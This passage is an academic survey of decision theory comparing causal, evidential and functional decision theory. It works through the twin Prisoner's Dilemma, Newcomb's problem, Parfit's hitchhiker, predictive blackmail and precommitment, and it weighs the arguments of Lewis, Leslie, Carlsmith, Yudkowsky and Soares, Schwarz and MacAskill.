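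A fellow prisoner is usually a poor replica, but Lewis showed that EDT can still recommend leaving the thousand. It does so when the average of the two conditional probabilities of a match is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the smaller sum to the larger. For a thousand and a million this threshold is 0.5005, the same as in Newcomb's problem. Twinky's threshold is higher because confessing saves her between one and five years, which is large compared with the five to nine years that her clone's silence saves her.

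Critics of equating the Prisoner's Dilemma with Newcomb's problem object that a prisoner who is confident enough that the other will choose as she does no longer has four outcomes to consider, so from her point of view she is no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This seems to be a disagreement about what to call her situation. Someone who trusts Newcomb's predictor also regards two of the four outcomes as very unlikely, and in both problems all four outcomes still have payoffs.

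If Lewis is right, people should answer Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma alike. Anyone who would take one box because the predictor is reliable should stay silent when her partner is similar enough to her. Lewis would have confessed however alike the partners were, and however certain they were of choosing alike, because each would be "ratted on or not regardless of whether he ratted". He also thought the comparison answered the complaint that Newcomb's problem is too fanciful to matter, since Prisoner's Dilemmas are common in real life.

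Some of what causal theorists say in defence of two-boxing works less well against an exact copy. In Newcomb's problem they can compare people whose boxes were filled identically, and among these people the two-boxers are always richer. But in a hundred pairs of exact twins, both members of each pair make the same choice, so no prisoner ever actually gains by confessing while her twin stays silent. The causal theorist has to rely entirely on the counterfactual that a silent prisoner would have gone free if she had confessed. A perfect predictor creates the same difficulty, but there causal theorists can reply that the predictor pays people to be irrational, whereas nobody is paying the twins. They can still say that silent twins had better opportunities, because each had a partner who was going to stay silent, though the partner's silence came from the same reasoning as her own.

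Schwarz, who thinks that Twinky should confess, offers a different explanation of why silence looks attractive. Somebody who wanted to build agents that do well in such situations could make them care about each other instead of changing their decision theory. If Twinky minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she wants to minimise the total, which is 2 if both stay silent and 10 in every other case. Silence is then never worse than confessing and sometimes better, so CDT can recommend it. But the concern has to be strong, because if she minds her clone's years only half as much as her own, she does better to confess when her clone confesses. The explanation also doesn't answer the original question of what she should do if she does not care about her clone at all.

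### Control without causation

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagined a deterministic universe whose two halves are mirror images. Whenever a man in one half throws a stone at a bird, his double in the other half throws one too, and two birds die. The man doesn't cause the second death, because his double threw the second stone. Leslie held that the man can still ensure it, in the sense that if he were to throw a stone, his double would too. Leslie called this relation quasi-causation. It holds in both directions at once, and it can run backwards in time, for example when a replica that runs faster than the original has already made its choice. Leslie thought it was as good as real causation for getting things done.

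Leslie applied the idea to a man who plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a computer replica of himself. The man bites his tongue and waves his arms about, and the figure on the screen does the same. According to Leslie, the man would be foolish to then confess because confessing is better whatever the replica does, since that treats the two choices as disconnected. The same table of four outcomes would apply if the other player were an actor watching the man and trying to copy him, and the dominance argument would obviously be wrong there. This is a good warning against reading dominance off a table, but it does not settle the replica case, because the man's choice influences the actor's, and causal theorists already refuse to use dominance when the choice affects the state.

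Probably the strongest case of this kind comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. An AI system runs on a deterministic program and wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of it, moves the copy so far away that no signal could pass between the two before both have chosen, and gives both the same inputs. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Under CDT, each system should take the thousand, since its choice has no causal effect on the other's. Yet unless a computer malfunctions, they logically must make the same choice, so each ends up with a thousand dollars when it could have had a million.

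Carlsmith illustrates the connection by giving each system a whiteboard. If one system wants certain words to appear on the other's board, it only has to write them on its own. If someone offered it ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, it would fail, however cleverly or erratically it behaved. He concludes that it controls what its copy does without causally influencing it. He uses software because two programs can be exactly alike whether or not physics is deterministic. Nobody in the story rewards irrationality, and the system does not have to commit in advance, because the argument for sending the money is equally good after the copying.

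He also objects to the numbers that CDT uses. Suppose the system is 99% confident that its copy will take the thousand. CDT then gives sending a value of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, and gives taking a value of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. But the system knows it will have a million if it sends and a thousand if it takes, so it should expect neither 10,000 nor 11,000. Causal theorists can reply that their figures are meant for comparing the effects of acts, not for forecasting what an agent will have if she performs one, and that the difference of 1,000 between the figures is exactly what the system's choice contributes. This reply makes their position somewhat less plausible, because people usually think of an expected payoff as something one can expect.

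A more serious objection is that Carlsmith's argument excludes too much. He sets aside the outcomes in which the two systems act differently because they are impossible. But only one outcome is consistent with the program and its inputs, so if the program will in fact take the thousand, it is also impossible for both systems to send the million. He can answer that while the system is deliberating, it doesn't know its own output, so both matching outcomes are open as far as it knows, but it can already rule out the others. This is a reasonable way to understand choice in a deterministic world, where he accepts that agents can choose freely. However, what the system can rule out depends on its evidence. Causal theorists agree that the system's choice is conclusive evidence of what its copy does, but they deny that it should rank its options by that evidence.

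So it matters a great deal which counterfactual one accepts. Leslie says that if the man were to throw a stone, his double would too. This is doubtful on the ordinary, non-backtracking reading, because a slight departure from the actual course of events in one half of the universe is enough to make the man throw, and his double's throw would require a second departure in the other half. Leslie's reading holds the symmetry fixed and lets the departure occur in both halves. Both readings are intelligible, and the example does not show which of them should guide a choice. It does show that the causal theorist's reading requires the agent to suppose that a connection fails, even though the connection is not a coincidence and she could not break it if she tried. The tickle defence does not help either, because Twinky can know all her own desires and still learn something new about her clone's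 choice from her own.

Leslie and Carlsmith both think the copy can be imperfect. Carlsmith allows for small copying errors, or for one system having a red hat and the other a blue one, as long as their choices remain strongly correlated. Leslie says he would trust a replica that was right 92% of the time, and that even 51% could be enough with a million minutes of freedom at stake against a thousand.

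### How functional decision theory reaches silence

FDT also recommends silence. It uses the same kind of calculation as CDT but applies it to a different variable, and it does not treat the match as a correlation.

An agent begins with a model of the world, which consists of a probability distribution P and a graph G that shows what depends on what. For CDT, the arrows in the graph stand for causal influence, and one of the variables is the agent's physical act. To evaluate an act, she intervenes on that variable, as in the smoking lesion, which on the graph means cutting the arrows that lead into it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed this operation, and its symbol is "do". If E is the expected value and V is how good the outcome is for her, CDT chooses the act a with the highest value of

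E(V | do(Act = a)).

The arrows into Twinky's act include those from whatever made her the kind of person who confesses or stays silent. Cutting the arrows into her act does not change the probability that her clone confesses.

For FDT, the model also contains variables for the outputs of mathematical functions. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, which should have most of its probability on 7336. Another variable stands for the output of the agent's own decision procedure when it runs on her model. This sounds circular, but she doesn't have to know the value of the variable in order to include it, and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can contain an accurate description of itself. She sets this variable to each possible output in turn, and chooses the output a with the highest value of

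E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a)).

In Twinky's graph, arrows run from this variable to her act and to her clone's act, because she and her clone both compute the function. If she supposes its output is silence, both stay silent and she serves one year. If she supposes its output is confession, both confess and she serves five. So the procedure returns silence, and she stays silent.

Being nearly certain that she and her clone will both be silent gives her no reason to confess. She would go free if she confessed and her clone stayed silent, but when she considers confessing, she again supposes that the function has a different output, and under that supposition her clone confesses too. Under FDT, she would confess if her partner were someone who confesses whatever her own procedure returns. There would then be no arrow from the function to his act, and confessing would get her five years instead of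 ten.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the arrow to the clone with an analogy. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world are working out 6288 + 1048. They may differ in design, but anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure the other does too. A cosmic ray, for example, might still cause an error, which weakens the connection but doesn't remove it. The connection doesn't require a shared history. If humans and aliens had built the calculators independently at opposite ends of the universe, the results would still agree because both would be doing the same sum.

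The analogy also shows which connections do not matter in FDT. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are correlated, but the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris had been green. By contrast, a scribe who writes down what the Paris calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different. Yudkowsky and Soares count this causal dependence as one kind of what they call subjunctive dependence, and the logical dependence between Twinky and her clone as another.

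FDT and EDT therefore agree about Twinky but can disagree about people who are merely similar. Suppose that two prisoners grew up in a town where people rarely confess, and that this makes their choices match 80% of the time. EDT recommends silence because 0.8 is above the threshold of 10/14. FDT recommends silence only if their choices match because they go through the same reasoning. Otherwise it agrees with CDT that they should confess. Even a difference in hat color is harder for FDT than for EDT, because a function's outputs for someone who sees a red hat and someone who sees a blue hat are separate variables. The agent needs a further reason to think that the two outputs would change together.

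### Who is imagining something impossible?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents who follow CDT imagine the wrong thing when they weigh their options. When Twinky considers staying silent under CDT, she imagines her act changing while the output of the procedure that produces it stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

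They use the same point against the argument from dominance. Confessing dominates silence if one holds fixed everything the act does not cause, including the clone's choice. If one instead holds fixed that both prisoners compute the same function, confessing gives five years and silence gives one, so silence dominates. Every rule for evaluating hypothetical acts has its own notion of dominance, and in their view an appeal to dominance merely restates CDT. They are right that the appeal is not neutral between decision theories. But it doesn't follow that these notions are equally good, and a causal theorist will say that hers is the one that matters because it holds fixed what the agent cannot change.

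The calculator analogy also has an awkward consequence for FDT. One can imagine a broken calculator that displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 without doubting any arithmetic. Similarly, a causal theorist does not have to imagine one function giving two outputs for a single input. She can imagine that the function returns confession and the clone confesses, but something goes slightly differently in Twinky's head and she stays silent. This is a strange possibility to consider when deciding what to do, because Twinky is not wondering what would happen if her brain misfired, but it is logically consistent. The functional theorist has to suppose that the function returns something other than what it does return, which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 being equal to 3159.

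A counterpossible is a statement about what would be the case if something impossible were so. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT depends on counterpossibles, and that the lack of a satisfactory account of them is its main drawback compared with CDT. They consider whether an agent could avoid the problem by asking what would happen if she used a different function, which is at least possible. But if Twinky alone used a different function, her clone would still use the old one, and she would be making the same comparison as CDT. For the clone's choice to change with hers, she would have to imagine the clone behaving as if the old function had a new output, which is again a counterpossible.

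Schwarz asks why FDT does not use a more modest supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who stays silent in this situation". Such agents could certainly exist, so the supposition is not impossible. If Twinky also holds fixed that her clone is an exact copy of her, the clone will be of the same kind, and silence will be the better choice under that supposition. A causal theorist would not hold that fixed, because what Twinky does now has no causal effect on what kind of person the clone is. The modest supposition therefore avoids the logical difficulty, but extending it to the clone still requires an argument.

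### Supposing that a function has a different output

Schwarz's main complaint is that nobody has explained how to work out probabilities under FDT's supposition. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. For example, they can prove that there are infinitely many primes by supposing that there is a largest one and deriving a contradiction. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, a principle logicians call explosion. If agents reasoned this way about a function that really returns confession, they could conclude that if it returned silence, the clone would stay silent, and also that the clone would confess. FDT would then give them no advice.

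Another worry is that the resulting probabilities would be incoherent. An agent who makes the supposition presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, since otherwise she could not calculate anything. She would then be certain both of the supposition and of arithmetic that entails it is false, which the rules of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT inherits a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from more basic conditions on preference and belief. Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes that suppositions leave probabilities coherent.

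He also asks what else changes when an agent supposes that a function has a different output. Causal theorists suppose that a particular person does something at a particular time. A function's output has no time or place, and philosophers have no good account of how to suppose something so general, even when it is possible. If FDT actually returns one act for one problem and another act for a slightly different problem, it is unclear whether an agent who imagines a change in the first output may hold the second fixed. If she may not, FDT could recommend an act in one situation because of the benefits of a different act in another.

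Schwarz shows how far the supposition reaches with the case of a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather have a miserable life than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. Followers of CDT in his position do not have children and live much better lives. Defenders of FDT could say that the father's circumstances were different enough for his choice to count as a different output. However, they need a general account of when two choices count as the same output, and they can't separate them wherever the result is unwelcome.

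Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. FDT also needs only a small part of a general theory, because Twinky has to work out only how her clone's behaviour would differ, not what else would be true in an impossible world. Both points have some merit. But mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent who follows FDT can often work out what FDT recommends. She would then be supposing something that she knows, or could easily discover, to be false.

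### Does causal decision theory need logical counterfactuals too?

Abram Demski, who has worked on theories like FDT, concedes that lacking an account of logical counterfactuals would be close to fatal if other theories could do without one, but he argues that they can't. He thinks physics is ultimately mathematics, so any claim about what would happen if a physical event were different is also a claim about what would be true if some mathematical fact were different. EDT has a related difficulty. An agent who can prove that she will confess gives silence a probability of zero, and probabilities conditional on silence are then undefined under the usual definition.

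The argument about physics is weaker than it first appears. A physical theory can be a rule that takes each state of a system to the next. To work out what would have happened if the state at noon had been different, we replace that state and apply the rule from there. The earlier history does not lead to the new state, so this breaks the laws of physics at noon, but it leaves mathematics unchanged. Demski has since accepted this reply and withdrawn the argument in its original form.

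Part of his point still holds. An exact copy's action follows mathematically from its program and inputs, so a causal theorist who gives that action a probability of 0.6 is uncertain about mathematics. Classical probability theory does not permit this, because it assigns a probability of one to every logical consequence of a certainty. CDT therefore needs a theory of uncertainty about logical facts, but not a theory of what would be true if those facts were different. A causal theorist holds her uncertainty about the program's output fixed while she compares her acts, and never supposes that the program has a different output.

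Demski also suggests that logical connections may be no harder to learn than causal ones. A robot that interacts with an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to conclude that it controls the simulation than to discover that they run on separate computers. Whenever it varied its own behaviour, the simulation would do the same. But this would be a poor experiment, because whatever makes the robot vary its behaviour also affects its copy. If the robot chose its actions by tossing a coin that the copy did not share, the two would soon behave differently. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that causal theorists have the advantage here. Pearl explained how to discover causal structure from observation and experiment, and no one has done the same for the other kinds of dependence that FDT uses.

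Attempts to fill the gap mostly start from uncertainty about mathematics. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has proofs of them, and improves those probabilities as it computes. Demski thinks it largely answers the worry about incoherence, because it keeps many of the virtues of ordinary probability without requiring certainty about everything one's beliefs entail. But so far it provides something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities than to a counterfactual. There are also simplified models in which an agent treats an act as possible unless certain rules of proof exclude it, which gives even a deterministic agent a well-defined set of alternatives to choose from.

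More recent work tries to construct the missing operation directly, by drawing a graph of logical facts the way statisticians draw causal graphs. The graph is based on which facts stop being informative about each other once a third is known. Twinky's act tells her nothing more about her clone's act once she knows what their shared function returns, so the graph should connect both acts to the function. To suppose a different output, she cuts the arrows that lead into the function, forgets whatever she had learned about the facts downstream, and calculates them again. She can forget these facts by returning to an earlier stage of her reasoning, before she had worked them out. A variant tests whether an argument for one fact would make it easier to construct an argument for another. This test would also work for facts she already knows.

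This partly answers Schwarz's worries. Explosion is less of a threat if the agent makes the supposition from a standpoint at which she has not yet refuted it, though this gives little protection to an agent who could refute it in a moment. The probabilities would still follow rules, though not the classical ones, so Joyce's theorem would need a new proof. The question of scope remains open, because graphs that fit the same facts about what is informative about what can imply different things about what would change under an intervention. The proposal also leaves part of the graph's construction to intuition, and a disagreement about the man and his father would arise in that part. The intuition is clear enough for exact copies with identical inputs, but FDT was supposed to cover much more than those cases.

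### Which function is it?

Even a complete theory of logical counterfactuals would assume that there is a fact about which function a brain or a computer is computing. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, denies that there is one. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two are running different algorithms. If a minus sign marks a positive number in the foreign country, they are running the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks that what the two physical processes compute depends only on how people interpret their inputs and outputs. So whether FDT tells an agent to take one box or two could depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

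This objection is weakest for exact copies. Any interpretation of Twinky's brain also fits her clone's, and it would be perverse to interpret two indistinguishable processes differently. The objection is much stronger against FDT's treatment of predictors, because a predictor's notes or computer model may resemble the chooser's reasoning only under a complicated translation.

Interpretation can also make too many processes count as running the same algorithm, even when the players are exact copies. On most accounts, a physical process carries out a computation if some mapping takes its physical states to computational states, and there are a great many such mappings. MacAskill points out that some process in the American economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm under one of them. If Twinky then supposed that the algorithm returned something else, she would have to suppose that the economy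 was different too, and that change could outweigh the difference in prison years she was trying to compare.

He adds that FDT makes too much depend on the difference between a predictor and a mere regularity. Suppose some physical condition tends to make people take one box and also, through a chain of ordinary causes, tends to put money in it. FDT treats this like the smoking lesion and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose part of the chain is replaced by an agent who looks at the condition and fills the box accordingly, and that this agent gradually becomes more sophisticated until it is modelling the chooser's reasoning. FDT's advice must change at some point, although each step is tiny.

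Demski replies that every theory that maximises expected value has sharp boundaries, since a very small change in the probabilities can change which act is best. That is true, but when CDT switches acts for this reason, the two acts are almost equally good at the point of the switch. If a process either computes the agent's function or does not, a tiny difference in the process can change the expected values themselves by a large amount. FDT could avoid this jump by letting dependence come in degrees, as it already does when a calculator sometimes makes mistakes. Its defenders would then have to say how much a crude model of someone's reasoning depends on that reasoning, and they have not done so.

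Demski answers the more basic question by arguing that people need facts about computation anyway. Many philosophers and scientists think that whether an organism is suffering depends on what its brain computes. On that view, if there is no fact about what a brain computes, there is no fact about whether the organism suffers. He agrees that a good account of computation should not allow every process to run every algorithm at once, and he treats this as a reason to look for a better account. His argument will not persuade someone who rejects the computational view of the mind, but it is a problem for causal theorists who take one box because they might be the predictor's simulation. Their reasoning assumes functionalism, so they cannot easily say that how a system works is only a matter of interpretation.

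## Parfit's hitchhiker, blackmail and the value of commitment

People often decide how to treat someone by predicting what she will do later, when she may already have what she wanted from them. The best-known case comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert, and the only other driver stops. He offers the driver a large reward to take him home, but he cannot pay until they get there. A blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies, and he never does anything that he believes will be worse for him. Once home, he would gain nothing by paying, so he cannot convincingly promise the reward, and the driver has no reason to take him.

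The stakes are higher in later versions. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, the hitchhiker is dying, and being left behind is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town and can't enforce payment, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky makes both people selfish, and the driver is Paul Ekman, who has spent his life studying facial expressions.

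Once the hitchhiker is in town, paying costs her $1,000 and brings about nothing she wants, so CDT recommends keeping the money. EDT recommends the same, because she already knows that she is safe and paying would be no further evidence of it. If she can foresee this in the desert, she can't honestly say that she would pay.

Suppose that the driver judges 99% of people correctly, whether or not they would pay. The expected losses are then

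would pay: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990

would not pay: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

People who would pay do better on average if the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time. As *Parfit's Hitchhiker* notes, the problem arises even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces.

FDT recommends paying. The driver's judgement depends on what the hitchhiker's decision procedure returns for someone standing in town, so when the hitchhiker considers keeping the money, she supposes that the driver left her behind. Many people agree that she should pay, though gratitude and respect for promises may explain part of why. To set these motives aside, suppose the driver wants her to burn the money instead. She would then be destroying $1,000 for nobody's benefit, after a rescue that can't be undone, and the argument for doing so rests entirely on the prediction.

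### A blackmailer who predicts her victim

A predictor can also threaten people because they would respond sensibly to the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The program then notifies the victim by letter.

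A victim who has received the letter must choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000, so CDT and EDT both recommend paying. The blackmailer can work this out, so followers of either theory are safe to blackmail. FDT recommends refusing, even with the letter in hand, because if the procedure returned "refuse" the blackmailer would probably never have started the program.

The recommendation depends on how often the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer. If she does so 0.09% of the time, refusers lose 0.0009 × 1,000,000 = $900 on average, while payers always lose $1,000. The two policies break even at 0.1%. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so FDT recommends paying. (Yudkowsky and Soares print this last figure as 0.011%, which looks like a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

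### The best disposition and the best act

Causal theorists usually reply that these cases conflate what kind of person it is best to be with what it is best to do. Schwarz calls it standard lore in decision theory that being irrational would sometimes be better for an agent. In his blackmail case, the victim can escape ruin by paying one dollar. She is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. He thinks it is insane to hold that she should refuse because people who refuse seldom receive such threats, since "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He admits that this is not much of an argument, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts.

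Parfit drew the same distinction in reply to the philosopher David Gauthier, who thought that if a disposition is worth having, it is rational to act on it. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) describes two people on a desert island, neither of whom can deceive the other. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. The victim might then do best to become someone who ignores threats. But suppose the threat-fulfiller misreads him once and threatens him anyway. If he ignores this threat, the bomb goes off. Parfit held that the disposition may have been worth acquiring, but that this does not show that acting on it is rational.

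Parfit accepts that it would be ideal to appear to have the useful disposition without really having it, but he grants Gauthier's assumption that people are too easy to read for this to work. The hitchhiker and the blackmail victim can't fake it either.

Parfit's bomb example supports the distinction more strongly than the hitchhiker does, because it is hard to believe that someone should let a bomb explode merely because he was wise to become the kind of person who would. However, someone who agrees about the bomb and still thinks the hitchhiker should pay needs to explain the difference. The small size of the $1,000 payment does not explain it, since the hitchhiker gains no more by paying than the man being threatened gains by ignoring the threat.

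### Binding oneself in advance

Acquiring a disposition is also an act, and it can have valuable effects. Suppose that the hitchhiker can sign a contract in the desert that will fine her $2,000 if she doesn't pay. Seeing her sign it causes the driver to expect payment. CDT therefore recommends signing, and on the numbers above she should be willing to pay up to 990,000 − 10,990 = $979,010 to do so. When she reaches town, CDT also recommends paying the driver, because $1,000 is less than the fine.

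Precommitment is an earlier step that causes or guarantees a later act, and it needn't involve a contract. If the hitchhiker could resolve to pay and knew that her resolution would hold, CDT would recommend resolving. But she expects to reconsider in town and find no reason to pay. A habit of not reopening settled questions would help her, and CDT recommends acquiring one if she can do so before the driver judges her.

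CDT recommends a commitment only if making it causes something good. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two commitments, one to take a single box in Newcomb's problem, offered before the prediction is made, and one to refuse to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. She accepts the first because it makes the predictor more likely to put the million in the box, and rejects the second because it does not improve her chance of survival. They infer that the two problems must differ in some way that matters to decisions, even though CDT recommends two-boxing and smoking for the same reason. A causal theorist can agree that they differ, because a commitment made early enough can affect the prediction, but no commitment can affect whether she has the lesion.

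The blackmail victim should also commit early to refusing. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, a binding commitment to refuse reduces her expected loss from $1,000 to $900, so it is worth up to $100 to her. If the error rate is above 0.1%, she should not commit. So before the prediction, CDT recommends committing to refuse in exactly the cases where FDT would recommend refusing after the letter arrives. Once she has the letter, CDT no longer recommends committing, because the commitment can't prevent the blackmail and would cost her $1,000,000.

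### A theory that recommends its own replacement

If an agent expects to meet many predictors, it would be simpler to change how she makes decisions altogether than to arrange a separate commitment for each. CDT may recommend this change if she can make it. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a serious defect, because they expect the correct theory of rational choice to endorse its own use. They also argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is rational to act predictably as if one had committed to it. Commitments take foresight and often money, whereas a follower of FDT needs neither. They add that anyone would be pleased to hear that their daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants, and that it would be strange if parents had to keep the correct theory from their children.

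Some causal theorists accept the charge. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Simon Burgess and James Joyce both hold that it can be rational to want one's later self to decide against the reasons one will then have. This position is at least consistent. CDT evaluates adopting a decision theory like any other act, by its effects, and these can differ from the effects of the acts the theory recommends. The hitchhiker's commitment influences the driver, but her payment comes too late to do so. Even if she should commit herself to paying, it takes a further argument to show that she should pay when she has made no commitment.

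Parfit had addressed a similar objection to the theory that each person should do whatever is best for herself. As Robert Merrihew Adams (1989) explains, Parfit held that the theory is indirectly self-defeating, because people are often worse off if they are disposed never to deny themselves anything. He did not think this made the theory fail on its own terms, because it can imply that people should acquire a different disposition.

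No decision theory could pass an unrestricted test of self-endorsement. If someone very rich decided to ruin everyone who followed FDT, its followers would have good reason to abandon it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore restrict the test to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem and not on the theory behind her behavior. They believe that FDT endorses itself in all such problems, though they have no precise definition of fairness. The hitchhiker's problem seems fair in this sense, since the driver cares only about getting paid. Schwarz objects that whether a problem is fair hinges on what "depends" means. A causal theorist will say that whether the hitchhiker gets home does not depend on what she does in town, so by her standard the problem is not fair. The restriction therefore can't settle the dispute without assuming an answer to it.

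The disagreement is also narrower than it first appears. Both sides want the hitchhiker to commit herself in the desert, and both expect her to pay if the commitment holds. They disagree about someone who has made no commitment and is in town because the driver misjudged her. If she keeps the money, she is $1,000 richer and still rescued. Causal theorists say that keeping it is rational, and also that she should have made sure in advance that she would pay. Holding both views is uncomfortable but not contradictory.

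### Predictions made before the rewriting

A CDT agent who could turn herself into a follower of FDT would not always do so. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, discuss an agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure and that will be copied. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to stop using CDT, because the copy will inherit the change. After the copying, CDT no longer recommends this, because each of the two agents treats the other as causally independent, although if one rewrites itself, the other will too.

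If an agent can rewrite itself at a time *t*, CDT would have it become an agent that always does what would have been best according to the causal counterfactuals as they stood at *t*. The new agent takes account of everything its design will influence, including any predictor who examines it after *t*. It ignores predictors who finished their work before *t*, even if they foresaw the rewriting. Arbital calls such an agent "Son of CDT" in its article of that name.

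Newcomb's problem shows how much the date can matter. Suppose a program can rewrite itself on Tuesday and will face the boxes on Thursday. A predictor reads its code, predicts with 99% accuracy what it will do on Thursday, and fills the boxes accordingly. The program chooses between a rule to take one box and a rule to take both.

If the predictor reads the code on Wednesday, the choice of rule influences the prediction:

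one-box rule: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

two-box rule: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

If the predictor reads the program's code after the program rewrites itself on Tuesday, CDT recommends the one-box rule. If the predictor read the code on Monday, the prediction is already fixed when the program chooses its rule, so CDT recommends the two-box rule, which is worth $1,000 more whatever the prediction was. This holds even if the predictor could foresee on Monday how the program would rewrite itself. The best design takes one box if the predictor reads the code after the rewrite and both boxes if it reads the code before.

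If the program will never learn the date, it must choose one rule for both cases. Let *q* be the probability of a Wednesday reading. The one-box rule gains 979,000 with probability *q* and loses 1,000 otherwise, so it is better when *q* is above about 0.001. A causal agent with even a small chance of influencing the prediction should therefore become a one-boxer.

Two programs with the same beliefs and goals could treat the same predictor differently because one rewrote itself a day earlier, which seems arbitrary. The causal theorist will answthat contracts also bind only from the day people sign them, and that rewriting itself on Tuesday cannot change what was predicted about the program on Monday, just as taking one box on Thursday cannot. That answer is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who rejected it in Newcomb's problem, so self-modification does not remove the original disagreement.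 The issue may matter little for people in practice, because hardly anyone has been the subject of a prediction detailed enough for the date of a commitment to matter.

The argument from self-replacement also supports FDT less than its defenders might hope. The theory that CDT recommends switching to agrees with FDT only about predictions made after the switch, and it does so for causal reasons.

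### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz responds to blackmail as he did to Twinky, by keeping CDT and changing what the agent cares about. If a victim is so proud that she would rather ruin herself and her blackmailer than submit, CDT recommends refusing, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. Schwarz thinks this answers the suggestion that evolution should have favoured agents who reject CDT, since evolution could instead have given agents who follow CDT pride and concern for others.

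The preferences must be strong enough to outweigh what is at stake. In the case of the $1,000,000 secret, the victim has to dislike submitting as much as she would dislike losing a further $999,000. The hitchhiker, whom Schwarz does not discuss, needs a much weaker preference. If she minds breaking a promise more than losing $1,000, she will pay in town, and the driver will be able to tell that she will.

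This approach does not cover Newcomb's problem. Schwarz says his proud and caring agent would still take both boxes, whether or not she could see inside them, and that such situations practically never arise. One could design an agent who hates taking second boxes, but that preference would be useful only in Newcomb's problem, while pride and concern for others are useful in many situations.

Pride is also less flexible than FDT. A proud victim refuses whether the blackmailer's error rate is 0.09% or 20%, and even if the blackmailer makes no predictions at all. Each refusal is right by her own standards, since she would rather be ruined than submit. But if pride was meant to help a person who cares only about money, it sometimes makes her much poorer.

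### Doing better in a problem and over a lifetime

Yudkowsky and Soares say repeatedly that FDT agents do better than CDT agents. Schwarz answers that this depends on what one compares. Suppose that the blackmailer who wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers considers 10,000 people who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse. On average, the results are:

| | People who receive the letter | Loss for each of them | Average loss for the whole group |
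|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Would refuse | 9 | $1,000,000 | $900 |

CDT followers are $999,000 better off among people who actually face the decision, but FDT followers are $100 better off when averaged over everyone, because so few of them ever receive the letter.

Schwarz accepts counting the problems an agent avoids, provided she avoids them because of her own dispositions. This is the right comparison for an engineer who wants to build an agent that will do well over its lifetime. He grants that purely selfish agents might do better by this measure if they followed FDT, at least in a world like ours, though not in one that punished FDT. For judging a theory of rational choice, he prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. CDT usually does better on this second comparison,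 but he concedes that he can't prove this comparison is the right one.

A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the cases in which CDT does better are impossible. If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, no refuser ever receives a letter, so the nine ruined people in the table do not exist. Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind, in which case some refusers do receive letters and are ruined, even if this is rare.

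We can also compare plans, which are longer than single acts and shorter than lifetimes. Causal theorists defend two-boxing on the principle that nobody should choose an act that she knows would leave her worse off than some identifiable alternative. Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle supports a similar one for sequences of acts, and *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* concedes that CDT appears to violate some attractive principles of this kind. The hitchhiker who spends $5,000 on a device that forces her to hand over $1,000 is not an example of such a violation. Simply paying the $1,000 would have saved her the $5,000, but that plan was not open to her, because without the device the driver would have left before she could carry it out.

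## Transparent boxes and the bomb

Defenders of CDT have their own cases against its rivals, and the best concern what FDT recommends to someone who can already see her situation.

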